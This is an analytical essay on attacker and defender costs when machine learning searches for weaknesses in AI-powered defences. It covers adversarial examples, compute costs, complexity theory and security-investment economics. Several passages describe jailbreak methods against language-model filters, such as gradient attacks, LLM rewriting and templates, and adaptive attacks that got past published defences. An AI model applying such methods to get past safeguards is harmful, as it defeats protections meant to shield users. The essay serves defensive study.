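# The cost gap between attackers and defenders when machine learning searches for weaknesses in AI-powered defences

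## What attackers and defenders pay for when the defence is a machine-learning model

An AI-powered defence is a detector, filter or automated defender that makes decisions using a machine-learning model, a program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing as rules. Attackers can use a second model to search for inputs that the defence mishandles, and the search sometimes takes a small fraction of the computation used to build the defence. The cost gap is the difference between what attackers and defenders spend, and its size depends a good deal on which costs are included.

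Three examples represent most machine-learning defences. A malware detector scores how likely a file is to be malicious, and the security software blocks the file if the score is above a threshold. A content filter does the same for text or images. Spam filters are the familiar kind, and newer filters screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. An automated network defender watches traffic and log-ins inside an organisation's network and may cut off a machine or lock an account, so its mistakes include disrupting honest work as well as missing intruders.

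### Why a trained model has inputs it mishandles

During training, developers show the model many labelled examples and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The trained model works well on inputs that resemble the examples, but training constrains its behaviour much less on other inputs, which make up nearly all the possible ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible hundred-word messages, and any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them. Ordinary traffic mostly resembles the examples, but an attacker can deliberately search for inputs that don't.

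Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition for a classifier *f* and an input *x* with true label *y*. An altered input *x′* is adversarial if the distance between *x′* and *x* is small and *f(x′)* ≠ *y*. For images, "small" often means that no pixel changes by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. For malware, the constraint is instead that the altered file must still run and do its damage.

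The image version is among the simplest forms of the problem. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged it largely unsolved after a decade of work. They add that researchers have struggled to fully understand why these weaknesses exist, so sparse coverage by the training examples is probably only part of the explanation.

### How the search works, and what access is worth

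The attacking program tries an input, observes how the defending model (called the victim) responds, and uses the response to propose a better input, until one gets through or the budget runs out. This program may itself be a trained model. For example, a language model can reword a message that a filter blocked, and a game-playing program can learn one opponent's weaknesses over many matches.

How much an attacker learns from each cycle depends on their access to the defence. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters. They can therefore calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input would push the output most towards a mistake. Each proposal is then an informed guess, and the attacker can run the whole search on their own machines.

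Some attackers have a copy instead. The copy may be the product itself, bought and installed. If it works without reporting back to the vendor, the attacker can test any number of inputs on it in private. The copy may also be a surrogate, a different model that the attacker hopes is similar enough for the same inputs to work on both. A surrogate is cheaper but less reliable. In *Risk Under Pressure*, a study that measures the compute used in attacks on language models, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) developed gradient-based attacks on one open model and tried them on another that stood in for a closed service. The attacks succeeded on 15% of the test requests, far below the researchers' 50% threshold.

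An attacker who can see only the model's answers submits inputs to the live defence and gets back a verdict, which may be no more than "allowed" or "blocked". Each query reveals little, and the operator can count queries, charge for them or cut them off. The operator can also change the model without notice. Rando and colleagues complain that providers of language models do this, making research results hard to reproduce. Such changes can also spoil an attacker's unfinished search.

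### From FLOP to dollars

Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For language models, Ehghaghi and colleagues use the standard approximation that running a model with *N* parameters over *L* tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 2*NL* FLOP, and the backward calculation that yields a gradient takes about twice that. A filter with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 500 = 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP to read a 500-token message.

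The same rule applies to an attack, whose total is the compute used in every round to run the victim, calculate any gradients, run any helper model that writes the candidates, and run the judge model that decides whether a try succeeded. The totals differ widely by method. Against one 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an openly published language model, the average compute spent by the time half the test requests had succeeded was 521 trillion FLOP for a gradient-based attack, 80 trillion for one in which a second language model rewrote the requests, and 41 trillion for one that used ready-made templates. Most of that difference would not have shown up in a count of queries.

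FLOP do not depend on the hardware, but bills do. Buyers pay for GPU-hours, hours of work by one graphics processor, the chip that does most machine-learning calculation. The conversion takes two steps:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second that the chip sustains × 3,600)

dollars = GPU-hours × rental price per GPU-hour

A chip's sustained speed is usually well below its rated peak. If a chip sustains a round 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, it performs 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour and runs the filter on the 500-token message in a fiftieth of a second.

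EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour for completed rentals of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, on 16 October 2026. The median advertised rate that week was $3.53, but it comes from a separate sample, so the two figures can't be compared directly. At $2.74 per hour and the assumed speed, screening a thousand messages with the filter costs about 1.5 cents.

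These estimates are rough because GPU prices vary with the chip's generation, the provider, the type of service and the contract, according to S&P Global Energy, which announced its own daily GPU price assessments in December 2026. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* puts the price of Nvidia's newer B300 at US$7.19 an hour, compared with US$4.55 a year earlier, though a newer chip also does more work per hour.

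Costs also depend on whether the buyer rents chips or buys tokens. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices, the price of using somebody else's finished model, plunged. An attacker who buys tokens could therefore have seen the cost of a search fall in the same year that a defender who rents chips for training saw costs rise, even if neither changed the number of FLOP they used.

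### Four measures of the gap

Writers on the subject use at least four measures, and a figure for one can be badly misleading when used in place of another.

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training-budget ratio | Compute used to find a weakness, divided by compute used to train the defence | How large was this search beside the making of this defence? |
| Cost per attempt against cost per item screened | What the attacker pays for one try, and what the defender pays to check one item | Who spends more in daily operation? |
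| Scaling slope | How fast the attack compute needed for a fixed success rate rises as defence compute rises, on log-log axes | Does a bigger budget help the defender keep up? |
| Total cost | Compute, skilled labour, access to the target, and the consequences of failure or detection | Is the attack worth making? |

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a malware detector with 100,000 GPU-hours, and an attacker finds a reliable way past it with a search that takes 500. The training-budget ratio, which is the attacker's search compute divided by the defender's training compute, is 0.5%. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the search costs $1,370 and the training costs $274,000.

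The attacker's search took a two-hundredth of the computing time that training did, but it relied on the finished detector. Every verdict that guided the search drew on the company's 100,000 GPU-hours of training. The two also did different jobs, since the company built a detector that handles millions of files and the attacker found one way past it. And the 500 hours cover only the search that worked. If nine others of the same length had failed first, the attacker would have used 5% of the training time.

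Cost per attempt covers only the costs that come after training. An attacker who uses a language model to write each message may well pay more per message than the filter's owner pays to check it, but the owner has to check every message, including the harmless ones. Suppose ten million messages arrive in a day and a thousand of them are hostile. If filtering costs 1.5 cents per thousand messages, the owner pays about $150 a day, or 15 cents for each hostile message.

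The attacker's cost per attempt also needs correcting. Dividing it by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, gives the cost of a success. Published success rates often can't be used this way. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe two models, one that an attack breaks on the first try and another that it breaks on the tenth. A test that allows ten tries gives both a 100% attack success rate, though the second took ten times the effort. Success rates for chatbots also depend on judging whether an answer was harmful, and Rando and colleagues point out that the language models researchers use as judges make mistakes and can themselves be attacked.

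Measuring the scaling slope requires attacks on more than one defence. Suppose the attack compute *A* needed for a 50% success rate follows *A* = *kD<sup>s</sup>*, where *D* is the defence's compute and *k* is a constant. Plotted on logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope *s*. If the company in the example quadruples its training to 400,000 GPU-hours and *s* is 1, the attacker needs 2,000 hours and the ratio of attack to defence compute stays at 0.5%. If *s* is 0.5, the attacker needs 1,000 hours and the ratio falls to 0.25%, so the company has lost ground by that measure even though its detector is harder to beat. If *s* is 1.5, the attacker needs 4,000 hours and the ratio rises to 1%. A defender can therefore be catching up even when the ratio is tiny. Researchers have measured such slopes on text classifiers.

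Compute may be the smallest part of an attacker's total cost. If we add invented figures of $30,000 for a month's work by two specialists and $5,000 for a product licence to the attacker's $1,370 for compute, compute is under 4% of the total. That total leaves out the risk that the company notices and closes the gap. Security engineers have long used a related idea, the work factor, meaning the computational effort an adversary must expend to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to apply the same standard to language models. They argue that a defender should aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth to realistic attackers, and need not aim for perfect robustness. That seems right as a goal, but a defender cannot tell from a FLOP count alone whether they have reached it.

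### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

Defenders can run the search too. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model as they train it and teach it the correct answer for the inputs that fooled it, so that it resists similar ones later. As a rule of thumb, an ordinary training step on one example takes three units of computation, one for the forward run and two for the backward calculation. If the developers first spend ten gradient steps looking for a harder version of the example, they use another thirty units, so training takes eleven times as much computation.

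The protection from adversarial training is only as good as the attack used in training. If that attack does not reliably find bad inputs, the model will not resist a stronger attack that does. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining adversarial training with another method were less robust than adversarial training alone.

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. A defence can do very well against a fixed set of old attacks and still fail badly against an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then took thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had passed their inventors' own adaptive tests, and circumvented every one with simpler attacks. They had white-box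 access and chose the thirteen to illustrate a range of ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. Accuracy also did not always fall to zero. The pattern has carried over to language models. Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose results Ehghaghi and colleagues cite, got past twelve recent defences with success rates above 90%, although the original tests had reported almost no failures.

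Much of the cost of adapting an attack is labour. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In 2025 Rando and colleagues wrote that people were still better than automated methods at finding worst-case inputs for language models. Both judgements predate the AI agents of 2026. If agents can adapt attacks, a large part of the attacker's cost shifts from wages to compute.

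### Which evidence answers which question

No single kind of evidence supplies all four measures. Computational theory can establish whether ruling out every weakness is harder in principle than finding one, but not what either costs. Economic models use assumed costs to calculate when a cheap search is profitable and how much additional defensive spending helps. Measuring training-budget ratios and scaling slopes requires controlled experiments on classifiers and language models, where the experimenter knows both sides' budgets. Benchmarks that set AI agents against published defences test how much of the skilled work a machine can take over. A trial against a commercial malware detector can measure what an outsider pays to get past a real product, though only for that product at that time. Field records and surveys come closest to measuring a defending organisation's total cost, of which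 the model is only one part.

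## Computational theory: finding one weakness and ruling out all of them

An attacker needs only one input that the model mishandles, while a defender who wants a guarantee needs to know that no such input exists. Logicians express this difference with the quantifiers ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for every"). Let *f* be the defending model, *x* an input that it handles correctly, and *B* the set of all inputs within a small distance ε of *x*.

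| Task | Statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | ∃*x′* ∈ *B*: *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)* | Some nearby input changes the model's answer |
| Verification | ∀*x′* ∈ *B*: *f(x′)* = *f(x)* | No nearby input changes the model's answer |
| Robust training | ∃*θ* ∀*x′* ∈ *B*: *f<sub>θ</sub>(x′)* = *f<sub>θ</sub>(x)* | Some setting *θ* of the parameters leaves no nearby input that changes the answer |

The verifier's claim is the negation of the attacker's, so exactly one of them is true, but they require very different evidence. The attacker needs only one input that works, which anyone can confirm by running the model, while the verifier has to account for every input in *B*. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 picture can change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, there are 17<sup>784</sup> versions of the picture, which is more than 10<sup>964</sup>. No tester can try them one by one, although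 mathematical methods can sometimes rule out many at once.

Robust training puts a "for all" quantifier inside a "there exists" quantifier, because the defender must find parameters for which no nearby input changes the model's answer. The defender also needs another condition, since a model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly robust but useless. For instance, the defender might require the model to label a list of known files correctly.

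### How hard the three tasks are

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) worked out the difficulty of all three tasks for ReLU classifiers. These are networks made of additions, multiplications by constants and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is the function max(*x*, 0).

Attacking such a classifier is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". Here the proof is an adversarial input, and "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

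The proof turns 3SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, into an attack. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a given formula. Marro and Lombardi build a network whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, with anything above ½ counting as "true". The network's answer changes only when the inputs satisfy the formula, so finding an adversarial input solves the puzzle. The starting input has ½ in every position and ε is also ½, so the attacker can reach every combination of "true" and "false".

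Proving that no attack exists for a given input is coNP-complete. coNP is the class of problems where a counterexample can be checked quickly, but a true claim may have no short proof. A program that always solved the attack problem would also solve this one, because it would report when no attack exists. Exact attack and exact verification therefore take the same computation for a fixed model and input. The attacker has an advantage because they can stop at the first successful attack and don't need an exact method.

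Robust training belongs to a harder class. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding parameters that make a ReLU network robust around even one input is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete (read "sigma-two-P"). An NP-style search could solve any problem in this class if it had a device that answers any NP question in a single step. Deciding whether White has a chess move that wins against every reply has the same form. In the proof, the network's parameters hold some of a formula's variables and the inputs hold the rest, and the defender must set the parameters so that no input makes the formula true. The theorem as printed connects the side condition on the parameters to robustness with "implies", which any parameters that fail the condition would satisfy automatically. The proof uses "and", which must be what the theorem means.

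Most theorists believe that the hardest problems in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> are strictly harder than those in NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, training a robust classifier is harder in the worst case than attacking one. Marro and Lombardi offer this as a reason researchers keep breaking new defences, including the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. Their explanation fits the pattern, but so does a simpler one, that inventors test their own defences too gently.

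They also list advantages for the attacker that no theorem covers yet. An attacker can learn about the model by querying it and concentrate on one input at a time, while the defender has to protect a large part of the input space without ruining the model's accuracy. Their own small networks for classifying colour pictures were 48–56% accurate on ordinary inputs after standard training and 45–51% accurate after adversarial training.

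### Why the theorems give no dollar ratio

A complexity class describes how the work needed for the hardest cases grows as problems get bigger, but not how much work a particular network requires. A method that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps counts as slow, but it needs only about a billion steps when *n* is 30. A method that takes *n*<sup>10</sup> steps counts as fast, but it needs 10<sup>30</sup> steps when *n* is 1,000. The networks in the proofs are also artificial. Marro and Lombardi chose them to encode logical formulas, did not examine how likely ordinary training is to produce them, and left the average case to later research.

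We also shouldn't infer a ratio of training budgets from the theorems because training a detector is a different task from the one they analyse. A company that uses 100,000 GPU-hours to train a malware detector is mostly trying to get good average performance on files like those it has collected. It hasn't tried to solve the Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> problem, so the GPU-hours don't measure how hard that problem is.

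Practical attacks succeed for a similar reason. An attacker doesn't have to find the closest adversarial input, or find one around every starting point, and can abandon a difficult case for an easier one. Attackers can therefore use heuristics, which usually work but come with no guarantee. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven heuristic attacks with an exact solver that finds the nearest adversarial input. They tested both on small networks, using about 2,300 test pictures from each of two standard collections. With fast settings, the pool overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial input by an average of 4.65% for handwritten digits and 2.04% for colour pictures.

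The heuristic run took about eight hours on one desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card. The cluster run, which included the exact solver, a slower set of heuristic attacks and some test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core). The solver still failed to find the exact distance for 12% of the digit examples and 16% of the colour ones, and the researchers left those out of the comparison. Their largest networks had about 80,000 parameters. A content filter with 8 billion parameters is 100,000 times as large, so this method probably can't give an exact answer for it, while a gradient-based attack on it remains feasible.

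### Defences that search at the moment of use

The theorem on training covers only defences that the developer completes before deploying the model. Marro and Lombardi show that a defence can reverse the asymmetry by running its own search on each input as it arrives. Their proof-of-concept method, Counter-Attack, does this with an adversarial attack. If some neighbour within distance ε gets a different answer, the system flags the input and passes it to a slower, more reliable judge, such as a person.

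The method works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker starts from a legitimate input *x* and finds an adversarial input *x′* within ε of it. Then *x* is also within ε of *x′*, and the model gives different answers for the two. An exact search of the inputs within ε of *x′* will therefore always find one that gets a different answer, so the system flags *x′*. To avoid being flagged, the attacker must find an adversarial input more than ε from *x* with no input within ε of it that gets a different answer. That problem is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard.

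The defender pays for this check on every input, including the harmless ones. For the filter that screens ten million messages a day for about $150, a search of 100 gradient steps on each message would raise the bill to roughly $45,000 a day, because a gradient step costs about three times as much as an ordinary run of the model. Such a search would also be a heuristic, so failing to find a bad neighbour would not prove that none exists. If the model is not very robust, many legitimate inputs will have bad neighbours too, and the system will flag them. The guarantee also covers only changes within ε of a legitimate input, a limit that may not apply to a malware author who can rewrite a whole file.

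A check that uses much less computation than the model behind it also has limits. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, which they concede may be contrived, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to seal but take a set amount of computation to open.

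### Anderson's bug hunt

Complexity theory treats the search as a single problem with an exact answer. In practice, both sides have limited time and look for flaws more or less at random. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001) illustrated how badly this can go for the defender by imagining an operating system with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to find. A lone attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year. The defender, who works for the army and has the source code and plenty of help, gets 10,000,000 hours.

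Together the bugs turn up at a rate of 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per hour, or one per 1,000 hours of testing. The attacker therefore finds about one bug in a year. According to the paper, the defender finds 100,000 and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug, but the stated hours give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. Anderson used the example again in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his security engineering textbook, with more hours on both sides and figures that match those hours.

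| | 2001, as printed | 2001, recalculated | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's hours per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Defender's hours per year | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Bugs the attacker finds | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Bugs the defender finds | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that the defender has found a given bug of the attacker's | 10% | 1% | 10% |

The correction strengthens Anderson's point, since a defender with 10,000 times the attacker's hours now has a 99% chance of missing the bug the attacker found. Anderson also wrote that the defender would find it after ten years. Even at 10% a year, random testing gives only about a 63% chance of finding it by then, and the attacker will have found nine more bugs.

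More generally, if there are *M* flaws and each takes an average of *T* hours of random testing to find, the attacker finds a first flaw after *T/M* hours on average. The defender needs *T* hours for a 63% chance of finding any particular flaw. That is *M* times as long, so in this model the attacker's advantage equals the number of flaws. In the example, finding all million flaws would take the defender about 14.4 billion hours on average, assuming that no repair introduces a new one.

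### When flaws are few, or both sides find the same ones

The example assumes that flaws are plentiful, equally hard to find and found independently. With ten flaws of the same difficulty instead of a million, the attacker would take 100 million hours on average to find the first, or 100,000 years at 1,000 hours a year. The defender would probably not have found any either, but that would hardly matter. Anderson considers a milder case in which only 1% of the bugs affect security. The attacker then needs a hundred volunteers, who still put in only a hundredth of the defender's hours. He says the defender could do better by removing a whole family of bugs with a single repair, such as a change to the compiler (the program that turns source code into software), or by making the security-critical part of the system small enough to search thoroughly.

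Overlap can reverse the result even when the attacker finds flaws just as quickly. Suppose the system has 1,000 flaws that each take an average of 1,000,000 hours to find. The attacker still finds about one per 1,000 hours. But the defender's 10,000,000 hours of searching are now ten times the average needed to find each flaw. The chance that they have missed the attacker's flaw by the end of the year is therefore *e*<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.005%, and they have probably found all 1,000.

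Real flaws lie somewhere in between. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the browsers Chromium and Firefox, cites earlier estimates that 1% to 9% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered. The study itself found that rediscovery rates differ widely between types of vulnerability and are higher for more severe ones. This helps defenders, because they most want to find the severe ones first.

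AI tools may be increasing the overlap. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted in April, Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the networking program HAProxy, said that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most of them were correct, he said, and the list now received duplicate reports of the same bug from different people every day, which had never happened before. In May, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), the kernel's security team wrote in its documentation that a bug found with AI is often found by several researchers on the same day. These accounts come from maintainers, who see only the bugs that people choose to report, so they leave out any duplicates that attackers find and keep secret.

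A small experiment also hints that different models tend to find the same easy bugs. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three language models six tasks, each with source files that contained a known bug, and allowed each model three attempts per task. GPT-5.5 found the assigned bug in two tasks, a Claude Opus model found it in one of those two, and Kimi K2 found none. The experiment included too few bugs to establish a pattern.

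How far this applies to AI-powered defences is uncertain. Anderson's bugs are programming errors, which people can count and patch one at a time. A weakness in a trained model is more like a region of inputs, and retraining may remove it, shrink it or create another elsewhere. Adversarial training comes closest to the compiler change when it makes a model resist a whole family of attacks at once.

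### Repeated attempts

The same kind of arithmetic applies to an attacker who keeps trying against one defence. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, meaning that one failure tells us nothing about the next, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

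The table gives this chance for *p* = 1% and for *p* = 8%, which is roughly how often one trained model got past a commercial malware detector.

| Attempts | *p* = 1% | *p* = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 56.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 81.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.98% |
| 300 | 95.1% | over 99.99% |

A defence that stops 99% of attempts is more likely than not to fail within 69 independent tries, and one that stops 92%, within nine. If an attempt costs a few cents, even 69 tries cost only a few dollars.

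Attempts are rarely independent, however. Suppose half of an attacker's malicious files get through 16% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is 8%, so the formula gives a 98.5% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. But an attacker who picks one file and tries it 50 times succeeds only about half the time, because half the files never work. The attacker would do much better to switch to a different file after a few failures.

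The results of David and Gervais show the same effect. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, or 28%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, three attempts per task would have solved about 62% of the tasks, or between three and four of the six. GPT-5.5 solved two, succeeding three times on one and twice on the other. None of its twelve attempts on the remaining four tasks found the assigned bug.

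*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines how failure rates fall over repeated attempts, using mathematics problems and harmful requests put to language models. On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over many problems, it often falls far more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few very hard problems account for most of the remaining failures. Anderson's chapter describes a similar slowdown in software testing. The chance that a single bug stays hidden falls exponentially with testing, but in a large system the chance that the next test fails falls only in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* tests. To double the average time between failures, the defender has to double the testing.

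Operators can also limit the number of attempts. If they lock each account after 20 tries, the attacker's chance of success per account is 18% at *p* = 1% and 81% at *p* = 8%. The attacker can open more accounts, but each one adds to the cost per attempt, and the operator may notice that the accounts are linked.

Detection limits the attacker's chances. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, each failed attempt has a probability *q* of exposing the attacker, and the campaign ends only at the first success or detection. The chance that success comes first is *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). With *q* = 5%, that is about 17% for *p* = 1% and 63% for *p* = 8%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. This limit does not apply to an attacker who owns a copy of the product, because they can search it without risking exposure.

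## Economic models: when a cheap search pays and how far defensive spending helps

An attacker who can search cheaply still has no reason to attack if too few attempts succeed. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, derive the break-even point from the cost of an attempt, *c*, the gain from a success, *b*, and the probability *p<sub>d</sub>* that the defence detects and blocks the attempt. The expected profit per attempt is *b*(1 − *p<sub>d</sub>*) − *c*, so attacking stops paying when

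*p<sub>d</sub>* > 1 − *c*/*b*

Suppose a successful attack brings in $10,000. If each attempt costs $100, the defence has to stop more than 99% of attempts to make attacking unprofitable. If each attempt costs $1, the defence has to stop more than 99.99%. The share of attempts that the defence can miss while keeping attacks unprofitable falls in proportion to the cost of an attempt. A detector that stops 92% of attempts would deter only attackers who pay more than $800 per attempt.

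The condition follows directly from the payoffs. Bashir and colleagues then simulate a population of organisations that attack and defend against one another and copy whichever strategy earns more. They find that defenders who interact only with their neighbours form clusters that suppress attacks. But in one of the settings they call favourable to defence, an attempt costs as much as a success brings in, so attackers would earn nothing even from undefended targets. With cheap machine searches, an attempt costs far less than a success brings in.

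The payoffs also leave out punishment and the loss of a method once the defender has seen it. If each blocked attempt costs the attacker a further *F*, the threshold becomes (*b* − *c*) ÷ (*b* + *F*). The table uses the same $10,000 gain.

| Cost per attempt | Detection needed, *F* = 0 | *F* = $1,000 | *F* = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | 81.8% | 45.0% |
| $100 | 99% | 90.0% | 49.5% |
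| $1 | 99.99% | 90.9% | 50.0% |

When attempts are already cheap and failure is expensive, making attempts cheaper hardly changes the threshold. A defender may therefore gain more by making the attacker lose something with each failure, such as an account or a working technique, than by trying to raise detection from 99% to 99.99%. This doesn't help against an attacker who tests privately on a copy of the product, because those failures use only compute.

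The condition also covers only per-attempt costs. The hypothetical malware attacker spent $36,370 on compute, specialists and a licence before using the result. At $10,000 per success, they need four successes to recover that money. If the vendor closes the gap after two, they lose money however cheap each attempt was.

### How much a defender should spend against a fixed threat

The best-known model of the defender's budget is older than modern machine learning. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with one set of information to protect. An attack occurs with probability *t* and succeeds with probability *v*, and a breach costs λ dollars. They write *L* for *t*λ, so the expected loss without further spending is *vL*. If the firm spends *z* dollars on extra security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*),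 and the expected net benefit is

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the one before, and that enough spending can bring that chance as close to zero as the firm likes.

"The Economics of Information Security Investment" (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) proves that, for two families of functions, a firm's best security budget is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without that spending. The best budget is often much lower. The families are *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)<sup>β</sup> and *S* = *v*<sup>α*z*+1</sup>, where *z* is the spending, *v* and *S* are the chances that an attack succeeds before and after it, and α and β measure how productive it is. For example, suppose there is a 40% chance of an attack,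 half of attacks succeed, and a breach would cost $1 million. The expected loss is then $200,000. If the first formula applies, with β = 1 and α = 0.00001, the firm should spend $41,421, about 21% of the expected loss. That reduces the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to about 35% and leaves the firm roughly $17,000 better off after paying for the security.

Weaker systems don't always justify more spending. With the second family and the same *L* and α, Gordon and Loeb find that the firm should spend nothing extra when *v* is below about 0.1, because the information is already safe enough, or above about 0.7, because each dollar reduces the risk too little. An AI filter that attackers can nearly always get past might have a *v* above 0.7, in which case the money would be better spent elsewhere.

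The 37% ceiling depends on the shape of *S*, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every function that met their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it does not by constructing functions that meet all the conditions and call for budgets of up to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped a smoothness requirement on *S*, the figure could come arbitrarily close to 100%. His examples resemble a security problem that a fixed sum can remove almost completely. If a $190,000 repair eliminates a $200,000 expected loss, the firm should pay for it, even though it costs 95% of the loss.

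The ceiling also assumes that the firm already has some security and that the extra spending involves no fixed cost. A company that trains its own malware detector, however, pays a large fixed cost before the detector blocks anything. Gordon and Loeb add that the model is not meant for catastrophic losses, and that firms have no simple way to estimate the probabilities it uses.

The model's main limitation for studying an arms race is that the attacker never responds. The firm can reduce *v* but not *t*, and nobody searches for weaknesses in the defences it buys. The model can represent cheaper searches only as a change in its inputs. If they double the chance of an attack in the example from 40% to 80%, the best budget rises from $41,421 to $100,000. Willemson pointed out that besides lowering the chance of a breach, security spending can raise the attacker's costs, which the model also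 omits.

### Bono's contest between two investors

In a model by Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, the attacker does respond. The defender chooses an amount *d* of AI to deploy and the attacker chooses an amount *a*. The probability of a breach is

*q* = *q*<sub>0</sub>*h*(*a*) ÷ [*q*<sub>0</sub>*h*(*a*) + (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)(1 + δ(*a*)*ds*)]

This is a Tullock contest, a standard economic model in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. The attacker's strength is *q*<sub>0</sub>*h*(*a*), and the defender's is the other term in the denominator. If neither side uses AI, the formula gives *q*<sub>0</sub>, the breach probability under conventional methods. The number *s* measures how much useful information, or signal, is available to the defender's systems.

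The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger, so *h*(*a*) rises from 1 as *a* increases. It also makes the deployed defence less effective, for example by finding inputs that a detector misses, so δ(*a*) falls. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. The discount has no effect when *d* is zero, because there is no AI defence to weaken.

An example with *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.2, *s* = 1, *h*(*a*) = √(1 + *a*) and δ(*a*) = 1/(1 + *a*) shows how the channels combine. These functions satisfy Bono's conditions but are chosen for illustration. With no attacker investment, four units of defence cut the breach probability from 20% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 5), or 4.8%. If the attacker then invests three units, *h* doubles to 2 and δ falls to ¼, which returns the breach probability to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8 × 2), or 20%. Stronger attacks alone would have raised it from 4.8% to 9.1%, and weaker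 defence alone to 11.1%.

| Units of defence | Breach probability, no attacker AI | Breach probability, three units of attacker AI | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 25.0% | 17.3 |
| 4 | 4.8% | 20.0% | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2.7% | 14.3% | 11.6 |
| 36 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 4.1 |

Doubling the defence from four units to eight lowers the breach probability only to 14.3%. The defender needs 36 units, nine times the original amount, to bring it back to 4.8%. The units measure how intensively each side deploys AI, not how much it spends, so the table doesn't show that three dollars of attack offset four dollars of defence.

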